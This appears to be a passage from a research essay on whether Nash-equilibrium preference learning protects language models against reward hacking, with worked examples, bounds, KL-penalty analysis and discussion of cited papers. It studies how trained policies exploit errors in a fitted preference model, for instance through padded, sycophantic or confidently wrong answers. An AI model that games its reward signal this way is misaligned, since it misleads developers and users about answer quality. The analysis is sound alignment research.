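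Suppose people actually rank h last. Then a beats the equilibrium policy two times in three, since it beats both b and h, and b wins five times in six. The opponent could always have played either response, but under P̂, a wins only 1/3 of the time against this policy and b only 1/2.

The opponent does keep the policy from always answering h, because P̂ correctly prefers c to h and a policy that did so would lose to c every time. If P̂ were wrong about that pair too, h would be a Condorcet winner and its share would rise from a third to 100%.

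A defender of preference games could build on this and argue that cycles dilute exploits. Liu and colleagues offer some support by showing that the equilibrium policy gives at least three different responses when there are no ties and no Condorcet winner. They also show that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows, if each labeller ranks all the responses in a random order. With three labellers, the probability of a winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Munos and colleagues add an argument about stability, using a cyclic population of three groups. A small change in group sizes shifts the equilibrium shares slightly, whereas reward maximization switches completely from one response to another.

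The four-response game supports this reply only in part. The result about random rankings covers the case where no response is better than any other on average. A response that P̂ consistently overrates is different, since it tends to beat most rivals for the same reason. A cycle in P̂ dilutes an exploit only if the cycle includes it. In the example where y₄ wins by one to three points, the other three responses form a cycle and the equilibrium policy still gives only y₄.

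Even then, the exploit's share of the equilibrium can take almost any value. In a cycle of three responses, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Gupta and colleagues use a game in which y₁ beats y₂ 55 percent of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 72.5 percent of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 72.5 percent of the time. The shares are 45, 45 and 10 percent, and y₃ gets the small share because the contest between y₁ and y₂ is close. If a preference model predicted that y₁ beats y₂ 72.5 percent of the time as well, y₃'s share would rise to a third, even though its own comparisons had not changed.

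The same rule gives very different results for h when the margins among b, c and h vary.

| b beats c | c beats h | h beats b | Share of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 100% | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 51% | 51% | 96% |

The fourth and fifth rows also limit the stability argument. The shares vary smoothly while the cycle holds, but a 0.2-percentage-point change in one comparison breaks the cycle and doubles the share of h.

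Training also may not reach the equilibrium shares, since self-play can keep circling the equilibrium when preferences are cyclic. The final policy from such a run may give h far more or far less often than a third of the time.

A wide variety of answers also doesn't show that an exploit has become less common. If P̂ treats ten paraphrases of h as equal to one another and scores each of them like h, they split the one-third probability that h had, and people still receive some version of h a third of the time.

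The cycle may also consist entirely of exploits. Suppose that under P̂ three exploits beat one another in a cycle, each winning with the same probability, and that each beats all 997 honest responses to the prompt. An equal mix of the three ties with any policy made up only of exploits and wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes answers honestly, so an equilibrium policy never answers honestly. It gives each exploit only a third of the probability. If people rank all three exploits below the honest responses, P̂ needs to be wrong on 2,991 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.6 percent.

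## When the guarantee carries over to human preferences

The opponent cannot correct errors in P̂, so how hard the equilibrium policy is to beat under human preferences depends on how accurate P̂ is. If P̂ is close to P\* on every pair of responses, the guarantee carries over almost fully. Fitted models are accurate only on average, so the guarantee that carries over is much weaker.

### Accuracy on every pair

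Suppose P̂ and P\* never differ by more than ε on any pair of responses. Averages over pairs then differ by at most ε too, so for every policy π′

P\*(π\* ≻ π′) ≥ P̂(π\* ≻ π′) − ε

P\*(π\* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − ε ∎

The first line uses the accuracy of P̂, and the second adds the equilibrium condition. If P̂ is always within 5 percentage points of P\*, people will choose the equilibrium policy's answer at least 45 percent of the time against any competing policy.

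No better bound is possible from the same assumption. Suppose that, for two responses g and h, P̂ gives h a win probability of 1/2 + δ over g, while the true probability is 1/2 + δ − ε. For any δ above zero, the only equilibrium is to always answer h. Its true win probability against a policy that always answers g is 1/2 + δ − ε, which approaches the bound as δ approaches zero.

The same argument applies to a policy that is only near equilibrium. If its duality gap under P̂ is γ, it wins at least 1/2 − γ/2 − ε of its comparisons under P\*.

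The proof assumes more than it needs, because the only errors that affect it are those in which P̂ overrates a response from π\* against one from its rival. P̂ could be badly wrong about every other pair without affecting the result. This is hard to use in practice, because developers can't tell which pairs matter until they have π\*, which itself depends on P̂. Distinguishing between overrating a bad response and underrating a good one doesn't help either, since by antisymmetry, overrating h against g is the same error as underrating g against h.

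A test score does not determine ε either. The preference model of Munos and colleagues disagreed with 22 percent of test labels, but its error could be larger or smaller than that. Even a perfect model disagrees with 30 percent of labels on a pair where people split 70 to 30. If 99 percent of people choose the first response, a model that puts the probability of that choice at 0.51 agrees with 99 percent of labels, but its estimate is off by 0.48.

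### Accuracy on average

Fitting a preference model reduces its average loss on the labelled comparisons, so developers can reasonably hope that its average error on similar data is small. Let D be the policy that produced the labelled responses, and let ε_D be the average of |P̂ − P\*| when both responses come from D.

The equilibrium policy and its rival produce different responses from D. Suppose that π\* gives no response more than a times as often as D does, and that the rival π′ gives none more than b times as often. These limits are *density ratios*. Any pair of responses then turns up at most a·b times as often in a contest between π\* and π′ as it does in the labelled data, so the average error grows by at most that factor:

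P\*(π\* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − a·b·ε_D

The product can be very large. Suppose g is an honest response, h is an exploit, and P̂ gives h a 95 percent chance of beating g when the true chance is 5 percent. The equilibrium policy always outputs h. The table shows how visible this error would be in a labelled set the size of the summarization data (92,820 comparisons) if g and h were the only responses.

| Share of h among labelled responses | Expected comparisons of h with g | Average error on the labelled data | True win rate of π\* against g |
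|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,700 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 1% | 1,840 | 0.018 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 185 | 0.0018 | 5% |
| One in a million | 0.2 | 0.000002 | 5% |

In the first two rows, thousands of labels contradict the error, so any sensible fitting procedure would correct it. In the last row, probably no label bears on h. The average error is then almost zero, but h is a million times as likely under π\* as under D, so the bound is vacuous.

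The factor b also matters, because if D never produced a certain kind of excellent answer, the inequality guarantees nothing about a rival that gives one. Gupta and colleagues discuss the condition that would close this gap, *unilateral coverage*, under which the labels determine how the trained policy compares with every possible response. They regard it as hopeless for language models, because alignment data cover only a tiny part of the space of long texts. Their own theorem guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2 − 2√(Cε) only against well-covered rivals, where C corresponds to a·b and ε measures how far the plausible preference models disagree on the labelled data. The theorem applies to a policy trained against a whole uncertainty set, and the ordinary equilibrium policy has no such guarantee.

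### Why training moves toward the errors

Training raises the probability of responses with high win rates under P̂, and a high win rate can come from quality or from error. If training instead moved the policy away from the data in a random direction, the policy would produce some responses that P̂ overrates and others that it underrates, and a and b might overstate the problem.

A small hypothetical example shows how strong this selection is. Let P̂ be a Bradley-Terry model over 1,000 responses, so that the equilibrium policy always gives the response with the highest fitted score. 990 of the responses have a true score of 0 and plentiful labels, and their fitted scores equal the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten have a true score of −0.5 and scarce labels, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. People would choose one of these ten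 over an ordinary response only 38 percent of the time.

The highest fitted score among the 990 will be about 0.32. One of the ten must be overrated by about 0.82 to overtake it, and this happens to at least one of them about 90 percent of the time. The equilibrium policy then always answers with a response that people like less than 99 percent of the alternatives. The errors are unbiased, and P̂ underrates the ten as often as it overrates them, but the equilibrium picks the highest fitted score, which favors overrated responses. With a hundred poorly covered responses instead of ten, one of them is practically certain to have the highest score.

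For real prompts, poorly covered responses vastly outnumber well-covered ones. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, describe policy optimization as amplifying a preference model's errors instead of averaging over them. They also measured how unevenly such errors are spread by training five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and testing the average prediction on 37,614 comparisons with new prompts. The reference labels came from a language model, not from people. The average prediction picked the wrong response in 24.3 percent of comparisons overall. The error rate was 8 percent in the tenth of comparisons where the five models agreed most and 40.6 percent in the tenth where they disagreed most. These were ordinary comparisons from the dataset, so the errors were already clustered before any policy was optimized against the models.

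### What the KL penalty limits

A KL penalty does limit how far π\* can go toward a response, even one that P̂ badly overrates. The limit follows from the form of the equilibrium policy. Because π\* is a best reply to itself, it maximizes

P̂(π ≻ π\*) − τ KL(π, μ)

over all policies π. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total, so the marginal value of every response must be the same:

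P̂(y ≻ π\*) − τ log(π\*(y)/μ(y)) = constant

Solving for π\*(y) gives

π\*(y) = μ(y) · exp(P̂(y ≻ π\*)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Formenti and colleagues include a short proof that every KL-penalized optimum has this shape and is unique, a result they describe as folklore. Here π\* appears on both sides, so the formula is an equation that the equilibrium satisfies and not a direct recipe for computing it.

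Every win probability lies between 0 and 1, so each exponential lies between 1 and e^(1/τ). Z is the average of these exponentials under μ, which makes it at least 1. Therefore

π\*(y) ≤ e^(1/τ) · μ(y)

No response can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the starting model. Summing over responses gives the same limit for any class of them, such as all answers padded with needless lists. The limit holds no matter how wrong P̂ is.

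If μ also produced the labelled responses, this caps the density ratio a, and the coverage result applies to the trained policy as a whole. Against the starting model, π\* wins at least 1/2 − e^(1/τ)·ε_D of its comparisons. How useful this bound is depends on τ.

| τ | Largest possible growth, e^(1/τ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 million |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ |
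| 0.008 | 2 × 10⁵⁴ |

Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 in their summarization experiment and settled on 0.008. At those values, the cap limits an exploit only if the exploit is extraordinarily rare under μ.

The exact equilibrium is easy to find when there are only two responses. Let g be honest and h an exploit that P̂ always prefers and people never do, so P̂(h ≻ g) = 1 and P\*(h ≻ g) = 0. The starting model gives h once in a thousand answers. Write p for the share of h under π\*. A response ties with itself, so

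P̂(h ≻ π\*) = p/2 + (1 − p) = 1 − p/2

P̂(g ≻ π\*) = (1 − p)/2

The difference is 1/2 whatever p is. Putting it into the formula for π\* gives the odds of h:

p/(1 − p) = (0.001/0.999) · e^(1/(2τ))

| τ | Share of h | Win rate of π\* over g under P̂ | True win rate over g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 97.8% | 2.2% |

Halving the penalty τ from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the exploit h from an occasional answer to nearly the only one. The two responses are equally common when τ is about 0.072. At τ = 0.008, h would make up more than half of the equilibrium's answers unless μ produced it less than about once in 10²⁷ answers.

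The example is extreme because P̂ gives h a win probability of 1 over g. If that probability is 0.55, the exponent falls from 1/(2τ) to 0.05/τ. At a τ of 0.008, the odds of h still grow by a factor of 518, and h makes up 34 percent of the answers.

A stronger penalty would suppress h, but it would suppress a real improvement just as much. Even if people always preferred h to g, as P̂ predicts, the equilibrium policy with τ at 0.2 would give h only 1.2 percent of the time. The formula uses P̂ and μ, which are the same whether or not people actually prefer h.

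The protection also has nothing to do with equilibrium. Suppose a developer trains a policy to beat some fixed opponent π′, with the same penalty. The best reply has the same form, with π′ in place of π\*:

π(y) = μ(y) · exp(P̂(y ≻ π′)/τ) / Z

If the opponent gives h with any probability q, then h wins 1 − q/2 of its comparisons and g wins (1 − q)/2, so the difference is again 1/2. A policy trained only to beat the starting model therefore ends up with the shares of h in the table, as does a policy trained to beat a model that always answers g. With three or more responses, the opponent can affect the result because it changes the win rates in the exponent, but the cap of e^(1/τ) applies to every opponent.

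The one real difference from ordinary reward maximization is this cap. The penalized solution to reward maximization is μ(y)·exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, and a fitted score r(y) can be very large unless the developer limits it. Win probabilities never exceed 1, so using them as the reward provides the cap, with or without a second player who adapts.

### Distance from the starting model and distance from the data

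The cap compares π\* with μ, but the errors in P̂ depend on the data policy D. The two comparisons are related by

π\*(y)/D(y) = π\*(y)/μ(y) × μ(y)/D(y)

The penalty limits only the first factor on the right. If the labels come from the starting model's answers, the second factor is 1. If developers reuse a dataset that other models produced, the second factor can be very large, and π\* can stay close to μ while giving responses that rarely appear in the labels.

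In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove that keeping a policy close to its starting model does not rule out reward hacking. They study direct preference optimization (DPO) and several related methods, which train a policy on labelled pairs without first fitting a reward model. Several of these methods include a term that keeps the policy near its starting point. For the proof, they construct cases with three responses whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best response makes up more than half of the labelled data, and a poor response appears rarely.

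Preference labels are random, so the poor response sometimes wins. If its true reward is one point below the best response's, the Bradley-Terry model still gives it a 27 percent chance of winning a comparison. If it appears only once and wins, training raises its probability relative to the response it beat, and no other labels lower it again. Rashidinejad and Tian show that, with probability at least about 0.1, the trained policy's average true reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best policy the model could represent. This holds for DPO with any strength of the term that ties it to the starting model, and for any dataset with at least two comparisons.

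The construction limits the policies in these cases so that no response can be more than e, or about 2.7, times as likely as another. In the case that Rashidinejad and Tian illustrate, the starting model gives all three responses equal probability, and no policy in the class has a KL divergence from it above about 0.12. The loss occurs even within this limit.

A counterpart result also holds for good responses. In this case, the starting model is already the best policy available, but the data rarely include a high-reward response, and by chance that response's labels are unfavorable. Training then makes the response less likely, and average reward falls by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least about 0.1.

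Neither result is about Nash methods. A preference model that generalizes well could compensate for a single misleading label, but the preference game itself has no way to do so. If P̂ simply reproduced the labels, one unlucky comparison would set P̂(h ≻ g) to 1, as in the two-response example. Rashidinejad and Tian note that their result does not contradict an earlier guarantee for one of the methods, because that guarantee assumes that the starting model produced the data. They call this assumption restrictive because training pipelines often use preference data from other models.

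Total KL divergence is also a poor warning sign for long texts. A policy that always gives the same response, one with probability 0.001 under μ, has a divergence of 6.9 from μ. Over a 200-token answer, that averages 0.035 per token, which would look like a minor change.

### Whether preference models have larger errors than reward models

With the same labels, a preference model without the Bradley-Terry restriction may have a larger ε than a reward model. Formenti and colleagues give a toy example. There are K responses to a prompt, and raters label every pair n times. True preferences fit a score for each response, with win probabilities linear in the score difference:

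P\*(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = 1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ

An unrestricted estimator predicts each pair from that pair's n labels alone, using the fraction that favoured the first response. A reward estimator scores each response based on its comparisons with all K − 1 opponents and predicts every pair from these scores, so each prediction uses many more labels.

Formenti and colleagues bound the largest error on any pair for both estimators. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

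unrestricted: √( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) )

reward: √( 2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²) )

For a fixed δ, the first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. The table below gives the bounds for 100 labels on every pair and δ = 0.05. Its last two columns substitute them into the inequality P\*(π\* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − ε.

| K | ε, unrestricted | ε, reward | Guaranteed win rate, unrestricted | Guaranteed win rate, reward |
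|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 31% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 25% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.015 | 21% | 49% |

This compares upper bounds, and a larger upper bound does not prove a larger error. In this example, however, the typical errors can be calculated directly. When the true win probabilities are near 1/2, the standard error for one pair is 1/(2√n) for the unrestricted estimate and 1/√(2nK) for the reward estimate. The unrestricted estimate's standard error is therefore √(K/2) times as large, or about 7 times for 100 responses.

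The comparison is less clear outside the example. Formenti and colleagues assume that a single score per response describes true preferences perfectly, which favours the reward model. In the population with three equally large groups and cyclic preferences, every response wins half of its comparisons on average, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 1/2 for every pair. The true probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so the error stays at 1/6 however many labels the developer collects. Under that reward model, always giving the same response counts as an equilibrium, but it wins only 1/3 of the time against the response that beats it, which is 1/2 − ε with ε = 1/6. For these three responses, the bound on the unrestricted estimator's error drops below 1/6 at about 90 labels per pair.

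Munos and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. With unlimited labels, the best-fitting reward model reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. Unless true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores depend on that policy and can become misleading as the trained policy moves away from it. With unlimited labels, an unrestricted preference model's predictions do not depend on the data-generating policy for any pair in the data. A reward model can therefore have errors that more data will not remove, although a preference model needs more data to fit well.

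Neural preference models share parameters across pairs and prompts, so labels on one pair influence predictions for many others. On the summarization data, Munos and colleagues also trained a reward model of equal size on the same labels. Its peak test accuracy was about two percentage points lower than the preference model's, which slightly favours the preference model on pairs like those in the dataset. The comparison does not show which model has larger errors on the responses that optimization selects.

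### When people judge the comparisons during training

Munos and colleagues describe a variant in which people replace the fitted model P̂. Each person's answer, a 1 or a 0, replaces the probability P̂ would have given. One answer is a very noisy substitute for a probability, but on average the update points in the same direction as if the algorithm knew the raters' true probabilities.

This reverses the result in the two-response example. When the policy starts to give h more often, the raters see h and reject it. The odds of h become (0.001/0.999)·e^(−1/(2τ)), so at τ = 0.1 its share falls from one in a thousand to about seven in a million. Coverage is also no longer a separate concern, because the raters label the current policies' own responses.

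The guarantee now refers to the raters. Let P_R be the probability that a rater picks one response over another in the conditions of the labelling job. The equilibrium policy is unbeatable under P_R, and the earlier inequality applies with P_R in place of P̂:

P\*(π\* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − ε

where ε is now the largest difference between P_R and P\*. If P\* means nothing more than what these raters choose on the spot, ε is zero and the guarantee is complete. If it means what users would choose, or what the raters themselves would choose after checking the facts, ε is the raters' own error.

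Careless mistakes do surprisingly little harm. Suppose that raters pick the opposite of their considered choice with probability f, regardless of the responses. Then

P_R − 1/2 = (1 − 2f)(P\* − 1/2)

for every pair. All the margins shrink by the same factor, and as long as f is below 1/2, the equilibrium without a penalty does not change at all. With a penalty, the effect is the same as raising τ to τ/(1 − 2f). If raters slip 20 percent of the time, a τ of 0.1 acts like one of 0.17, and training is more cautious.

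The guarantee can fail to carry over when raters' mistakes depend on the response. In the first example, A, the confident mistake, beats B 75 percent of the time under P̂ and only 30 percent under P\*. Suppose that the 75 percent comes from raters in a hurry and the 30 percent from readers who check the claims. Self-play with the hurried raters then leads to the same policy as self-play with the faulty P̂, which always answers A and loses to B in 70 percent of comparisons among readers who check. The raters would see A thousands of times during training, and each time most of them would choose it.

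## The robustness these games do offer, and how it is misread

Munos and colleagues name three advantages of Nash learning over ordinary RLHF. A preference model can represent a wider range of human preferences, it depends less on the data developers happened to collect, and the equilibrium may fit diverse preferences better. They do not list resistance to reward hacking. The three advantages are real under stated conditions, and later papers claim others, but each removes a particular error, which is usually not the error that matters for exploitation of the preference model.

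### Mixed populations

The best case for the equilibrium comes from a population that disagrees with itself. Munos and colleagues also let the group sizes vary in their cyclic three-group population. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, Type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, Type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂, and each type is indifferent otherwise. Type 1 makes up a share 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. Averaging over the types gives

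P\*(y₂ ≻ y₁) = (1/3 − ε) · 1 + (2/3 + ε) · 1/2 = 2/3 − ε/2

P\*(y₁ ≻ y₃) = P\*(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4

These preferences form a cycle, so each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two responses. The margins are 1/6 − ε/2 for y₂ over y₁ and 1/6 + ε/4 for the other two pairs. The equilibrium policy therefore chooses y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each, and y₃ with probability 1/3 − ε.

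A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels on every pair ranks the responses by average win rate. These averages are 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 for y₃ and 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂. So y₁ has the highest score when ε is positive, and y₂ does when ε is negative.

| ε | Equilibrium shares of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Reward maximizer always gives |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 28%, 28%, 43% | y₂ |
| −0.01 | 33%, 33%, 34% | y₂ |
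| 0.01 | 34%, 34%, 32% | y₁ |
| 0.1 | 38%, 38%, 23% | y₁ |

This stability is useful in practice. Suppose the three types are equally common, but a developer recruits too few Type 1 annotators, so that the labels reflect an ε of 0.1. In the real population, the best rival to the resulting equilibrium policy wins 52.5 percent of comparisons, while the best rival to the reward maximizer, which always gives y₁, wins 67 percent.

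The jump occurs in full only when reward is maximized without a KL penalty. For small ε, the fitted scores are about ε, −ε and 0. With a uniform reference policy, ε = 0.01 and a penalty weight τ of 0.1, the policy that maximizes penalized reward gives the three responses 37, 30 and 33 percent of the time. At τ = 0.008, it gives them 73, 6 and 21 percent of the time, so a weak penalty leaves most of the jump in place.

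Munos and colleagues also describe the equilibrium as better aligned with the diversity of preferences, since each type favours one of the three responses. That holds when the types are equally common. But the equilibrium shares are the ones that make the policy hard to beat, and these need not match the share of people who favour each response. In this example, at ε = 0.1, Type 1 shrinks to 23 percent of the population, while its favourite response, y₂, rises to 38 percent of the answers. Type 3 grows to 38 percent of the population, while its favourite, y₃, falls to 23 percent of the answers.

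The error that the preference model removes here is *misspecification*, meaning that no setting of the parameters of a model with a single score per response can match the true preferences. Misspecification makes the reward maximizer lose heavily to one particular rival, but y₁ still wins about half of its comparisons against an even mixture of the three, so people do not dislike it in general. Padding and sycophancy are different because when P̂ overrates padded answers, it overrates them against almost everything. A single score per response can represent that mistake, and a model that can also represent cycles can still make it.

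### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues give a reason to think misspecification is the normal case. They prove that a reward model can represent the preferences of a group of labellers if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also show that if at least three labellers each rank n responses in an independent random order, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

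The case of three labellers shows why. Three labellers can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, 12 of which produce a majority cycle, so a given triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 triples that share no members, and their outcomes are independent. The chance that none of the 100 forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

A single cycle is enough to make the reward model fail in this sense, even a cycle among three answers that nobody would want. The assumption also ignores whatever labellers agree on. If they all rank correct answers above wrong ones, cycles can form only among the correct answers or among the wrong ones, and a reward model can still score every correct answer above every wrong one. The theorem is a good reason not to treat Bradley-Terry as exact, but it gives no estimate of how much harm the misspecification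 does in practice.

If P\* describes a randomly chosen person, a cycle can reflect real disagreement between groups. Formenti and colleagues argue that developers should instead read a preference probability as one decision maker's confidence in preferring a response. Disagreement between groups would then no longer explain a cycle, and a developer would need another reason to preserve it.

### The cost of dropping the single score

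Some cycles in a fitted model will be false. Formenti and colleagues note that language models acting as judges are routinely intransitive, and developers often build preference models from language models. Among the three responses from the start of this account, people prefer A to B and B to C 75 percent of the time each, and A to C 90 percent of the time. Suppose that P̂ is right about the first two pairs but gives C a 60 percent chance of beating A. The equilibrium policy for this false cycle answers A and C 42 percent of the time each, and B 17 percent. People would prefer a policy that always answers A to this one 71 percent of the time.

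A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same three win rates would rank A first, because A has the highest average, and reward maximization would then always give A. Here, requiring preferences to fit on a single scale corrects the error. The same requirement does harm when the cycle is real, so a developer needs to know whether it is, and cannot tell from P̂ alone.

Theory also shows a disadvantage of the more general model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) studies a version of the game in which the language model's parameters stay fixed. The system draws N answers to a prompt, uses P̂ to compare them with each other, and randomizes among them according to the equilibrium of that small game. The paper's bounds depend on *coverage*, which it defines for a policy π as the average of π(y)/μ(y) over the responses that π gives. For a policy that always gives the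 same response, coverage is 1 divided by that response's probability under μ.

With a reward model, the best achievable loss grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient of the policy that developers want to match. With general preferences, it grows in proportion to the largest coverage coefficient of any policy. If the starting model gives the ideal answer once in 10,000 times and its rarest answer once in a million times, the first factor is 100 and the second is a million. The bounds measure model error in different units, so these factors do not show how much worse the general method will be on a given problem. They do show that poor coverage hurts more without the single scale, as Hosseini and colleagues also point out.

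### Fixed opponents and the data distribution

Methods such as identity preference optimisation train a policy to beat whichever policy produced the labelled data. Calandriello and colleagues give independence from that policy as one reason to seek an equilibrium, and a small example supports them. If the three types in the population above are equally common, and the data policy gives y₁ 60 percent of the time and the others 20 percent each, then y₂ has the highest win rate against the data policy, at 57 percent. A method that plays against this fixed opponent will therefore tend toward always giving y₂, which loses to y₃ two times in three. The equilibrium policy, an even mixture of the three responses, wins half of its comparisons against every rival.

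Reward maximization makes the same choice, because a reward model fitted to unlimited labels also ranks responses by their win rate against the data policy. If the data policy gave y₂ 60 percent of the time instead, y₃ would rank first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. An unrestricted preference model avoids this problem.

Developers often repeat the cycle of collecting labels, fitting a model and training a policy. Munos and colleagues argue that developers must relearn a reward model from scratch in each round because the responses in the data have changed, whereas they can keep a preference model and add to it. This is probably the advantage that bears most directly on exploitation, since each round brings labels on the responses that the last policy favoured. But the correction comes from those labels, which developers can also collect for a reward model. A preference model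 kept between rounds also retains its errors until some label contradicts them.

Munos and colleagues call the preference model "essentially invariant" to the data distribution, but their caveat about finite data limits the claim. The invariance holds where labels are plentiful, and an exploit response there would already have lost many comparisons, so exploits concentrate where labels are scarce.

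Calandriello and colleagues argue separately for sampling from the current policy. A method that trains on a fixed dataset can settle on responses outside the data and still have a low training loss, because the data contains no comparisons involving them. Fresh samples bring the policy's current responses into training, but a bad response still loses probability only if P̂ rates it as bad.

Training against more opponents does not change this. Wu, Huang and colleagues argue that training against a single opponent causes oscillation and narrow exploration, and their multiplayer method trains each policy against a population. But in the version for which they prove convergence, one source of preferences decides every comparison, so a response that it overrates against one opponent's answers will usually win against the others' answers too.

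### Noisy labels

Swamy and colleagues present their method, SPO, as handling stochastic preferences, where the same two responses can get different verdicts on different occasions. The game is robust to this noise because random errors shrink every margin equally and so do not move the unpenalized equilibrium.

Noise does make learning slower. Distinguishing a 55 percent preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 labels. If labelers slip 20 percent of the time, the apparent preference falls to 53 percent, and the same test takes about 1,100 labels.

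This tolerance depends on noise that is independent across comparisons, so that errors in one offset errors in another. Unlike a careless rater, a fitted model P̂ repeats the same errors. If a few misleading labels led it to favour h over g, it does so every time the two are compared for the rest of training. The policy is therefore trained on a consistent signal, and averaging over more samples estimates the error more precisely without removing it.

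*S-SPPO* (2026) identifies a failure of this sort in self-play preference optimization. The preference model sometimes strongly favours one of two responses that mean the same thing, and the policy then degenerates. For example, suppose that P̂ gives one wording a 90 percent chance of beating another that people consider equivalent. If the two start out equally likely, 12 rounds of self-play with a step size of 1 make the first wording about 120 times as likely as the second. The responses are no worse at that point, but they have lost their variety. If the favoured wording also contained a flaw that P̂ missed, the same process would spread the flaw.

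According to *S-SPPO*, standard training often "forces models to fit noise in the reward model". To address this, the paper calibrates both the preference signal and the policy's internal representations, and proves that the calibrated game is still constant-sum. The original game was also constant-sum, so any improvement must come from the better signal.

### An argument that changes its meaning halfway

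These advantages make it easy to believe something stronger. Few researchers spell out the reasoning, but it runs roughly like this:

- No policy beats an equilibrium policy.
- An honest policy beats a policy that hacks.
- Therefore an equilibrium policy does not hack.

The argument is invalid because it uses "beats" in two senses. The theorem shows that no policy beats π\* under P̂, but an honest policy beats a hacking one in human judgments.

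| Claim | If P̂ decides | If people decide |
|---|---|---|
| No policy beats an equilibrium policy | True, by the theorem | Unsupported |
| An honest policy beats a policy that hacks | False whenever P̂ favours the hack | True |

By definition, people prefer the starting model's answers to those of a policy that exploits P̂, which gives the bottom-right entry. Only the first claim is true in the left column, and only the second is true in the right column, so neither column supports the conclusion.

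In the earlier example, P̂ gives the exploit h a 95 percent chance of beating the honest response g, but people choose h 5 percent of the time. No policy beats always answering h under P̂, yet when people judge the comparisons, an honest policy beats it 95 percent of the time.

A defender could repair the argument by assuming that P̂ is accurate on every pair. The conclusion would then hold up to the size of the largest error, but it would depend on the accuracy of P̂, which the game does not help establish.

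The theorem is more useful when people prefer a rival to π\*, because it then gives a lower limit on the preference model's error. Without a KL penalty, P̂ must give π\* at least half of its comparisons against any rival. If people choose the starting model over π\* 70 percent of the time, for example, P̂ overrates π\*'s answers by at least 20 percentage points, averaged over those comparisons. For a policy that is only near equilibrium, developers have to subtract half of its duality gap from the limit.

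### Two meanings of "exploit", several of "robust"

Part of the confusion comes from two meanings of "exploit". In game theory, an opponent exploits a policy by choosing a strategy that gains against it, and the rules of the game define what counts as a gain. Wu and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe a well-aligned policy as one "that competing policies cannot exploit". In the literature on reward hacking, a policy exploits the preference model by getting wins from it that people would not have awarded.

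A policy's exploitability is independent of whether it exploits P̂. In the example above, a policy that always answers h has zero exploitability, yet it exploits P̂ in every comparison with g. If P̂ were correct, the same policy would have high exploitability but would just be performing badly, not exploiting P̂. A drop in exploitability during training therefore shows that the policy moved closer to equilibrium, but not whether it is hacking P̂.

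"Robust" has more meanings than "exploit", and papers often leave the reader to work out which one applies.

| Who | Robust to changes in | Can P̂ be wrong about people's preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues, mixed populations | the proportions of annotator types | only through a skewed sample of annotators |
| Calandriello and colleagues | the policy that produced the data | the claim does not address it |
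| Swamy and colleagues | random variation in each verdict | the claim does not address it |
| Hosseini and colleagues, second algorithm | the strength of a regularization term | same P̂ at every strength |
| Ahmed and colleagues | the preference model, within a chosen set | yes, within that set |

Ahmed and colleagues' method is the only one in the table that lets the preference model vary while the policy trains. The others hold it fixed or include no account of what happens when it is wrong.

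### What researchers have claimed

The original Nash learning paper contains the remark that most directly links the method to reward hacking. While discussing earlier work, Munos and colleagues write that optimizing directly for preferences, instead of for a learned scalar reward, has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", which they describe as agents maximizing a reward without doing what the designers intended.

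The remark is worded only as a possibility, and it concerns the training signal without mentioning the equilibrium. Taken literally, it fits the variant in which people judge every comparison, where there is no fitted model to exploit. In the main method, developers first fit a preference model, and Munos and colleagues explain that its output "serves as a reward" for the policy, so their own description of hacking applies to that reward. They do not test the remark, and they decline to claim that their experiments show Nash learning is better than RLHF, partly because the comparison depends on the quality of each learned model.

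Skipping the fitted model does not solve the problem either. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, yet the single misleading label in the proof by Rashidinejad and Tian still makes it fail.

Hosseini and colleagues come closer to the stronger reading. They write that best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, reduces preference information to one number and "could result in reward hacking". They offer Best-of-Nash, the equilibrium over sampled answers described earlier, as an alternative. A reader could easily conclude that selecting answers by equilibrium instead of by highest score removes the hacking.

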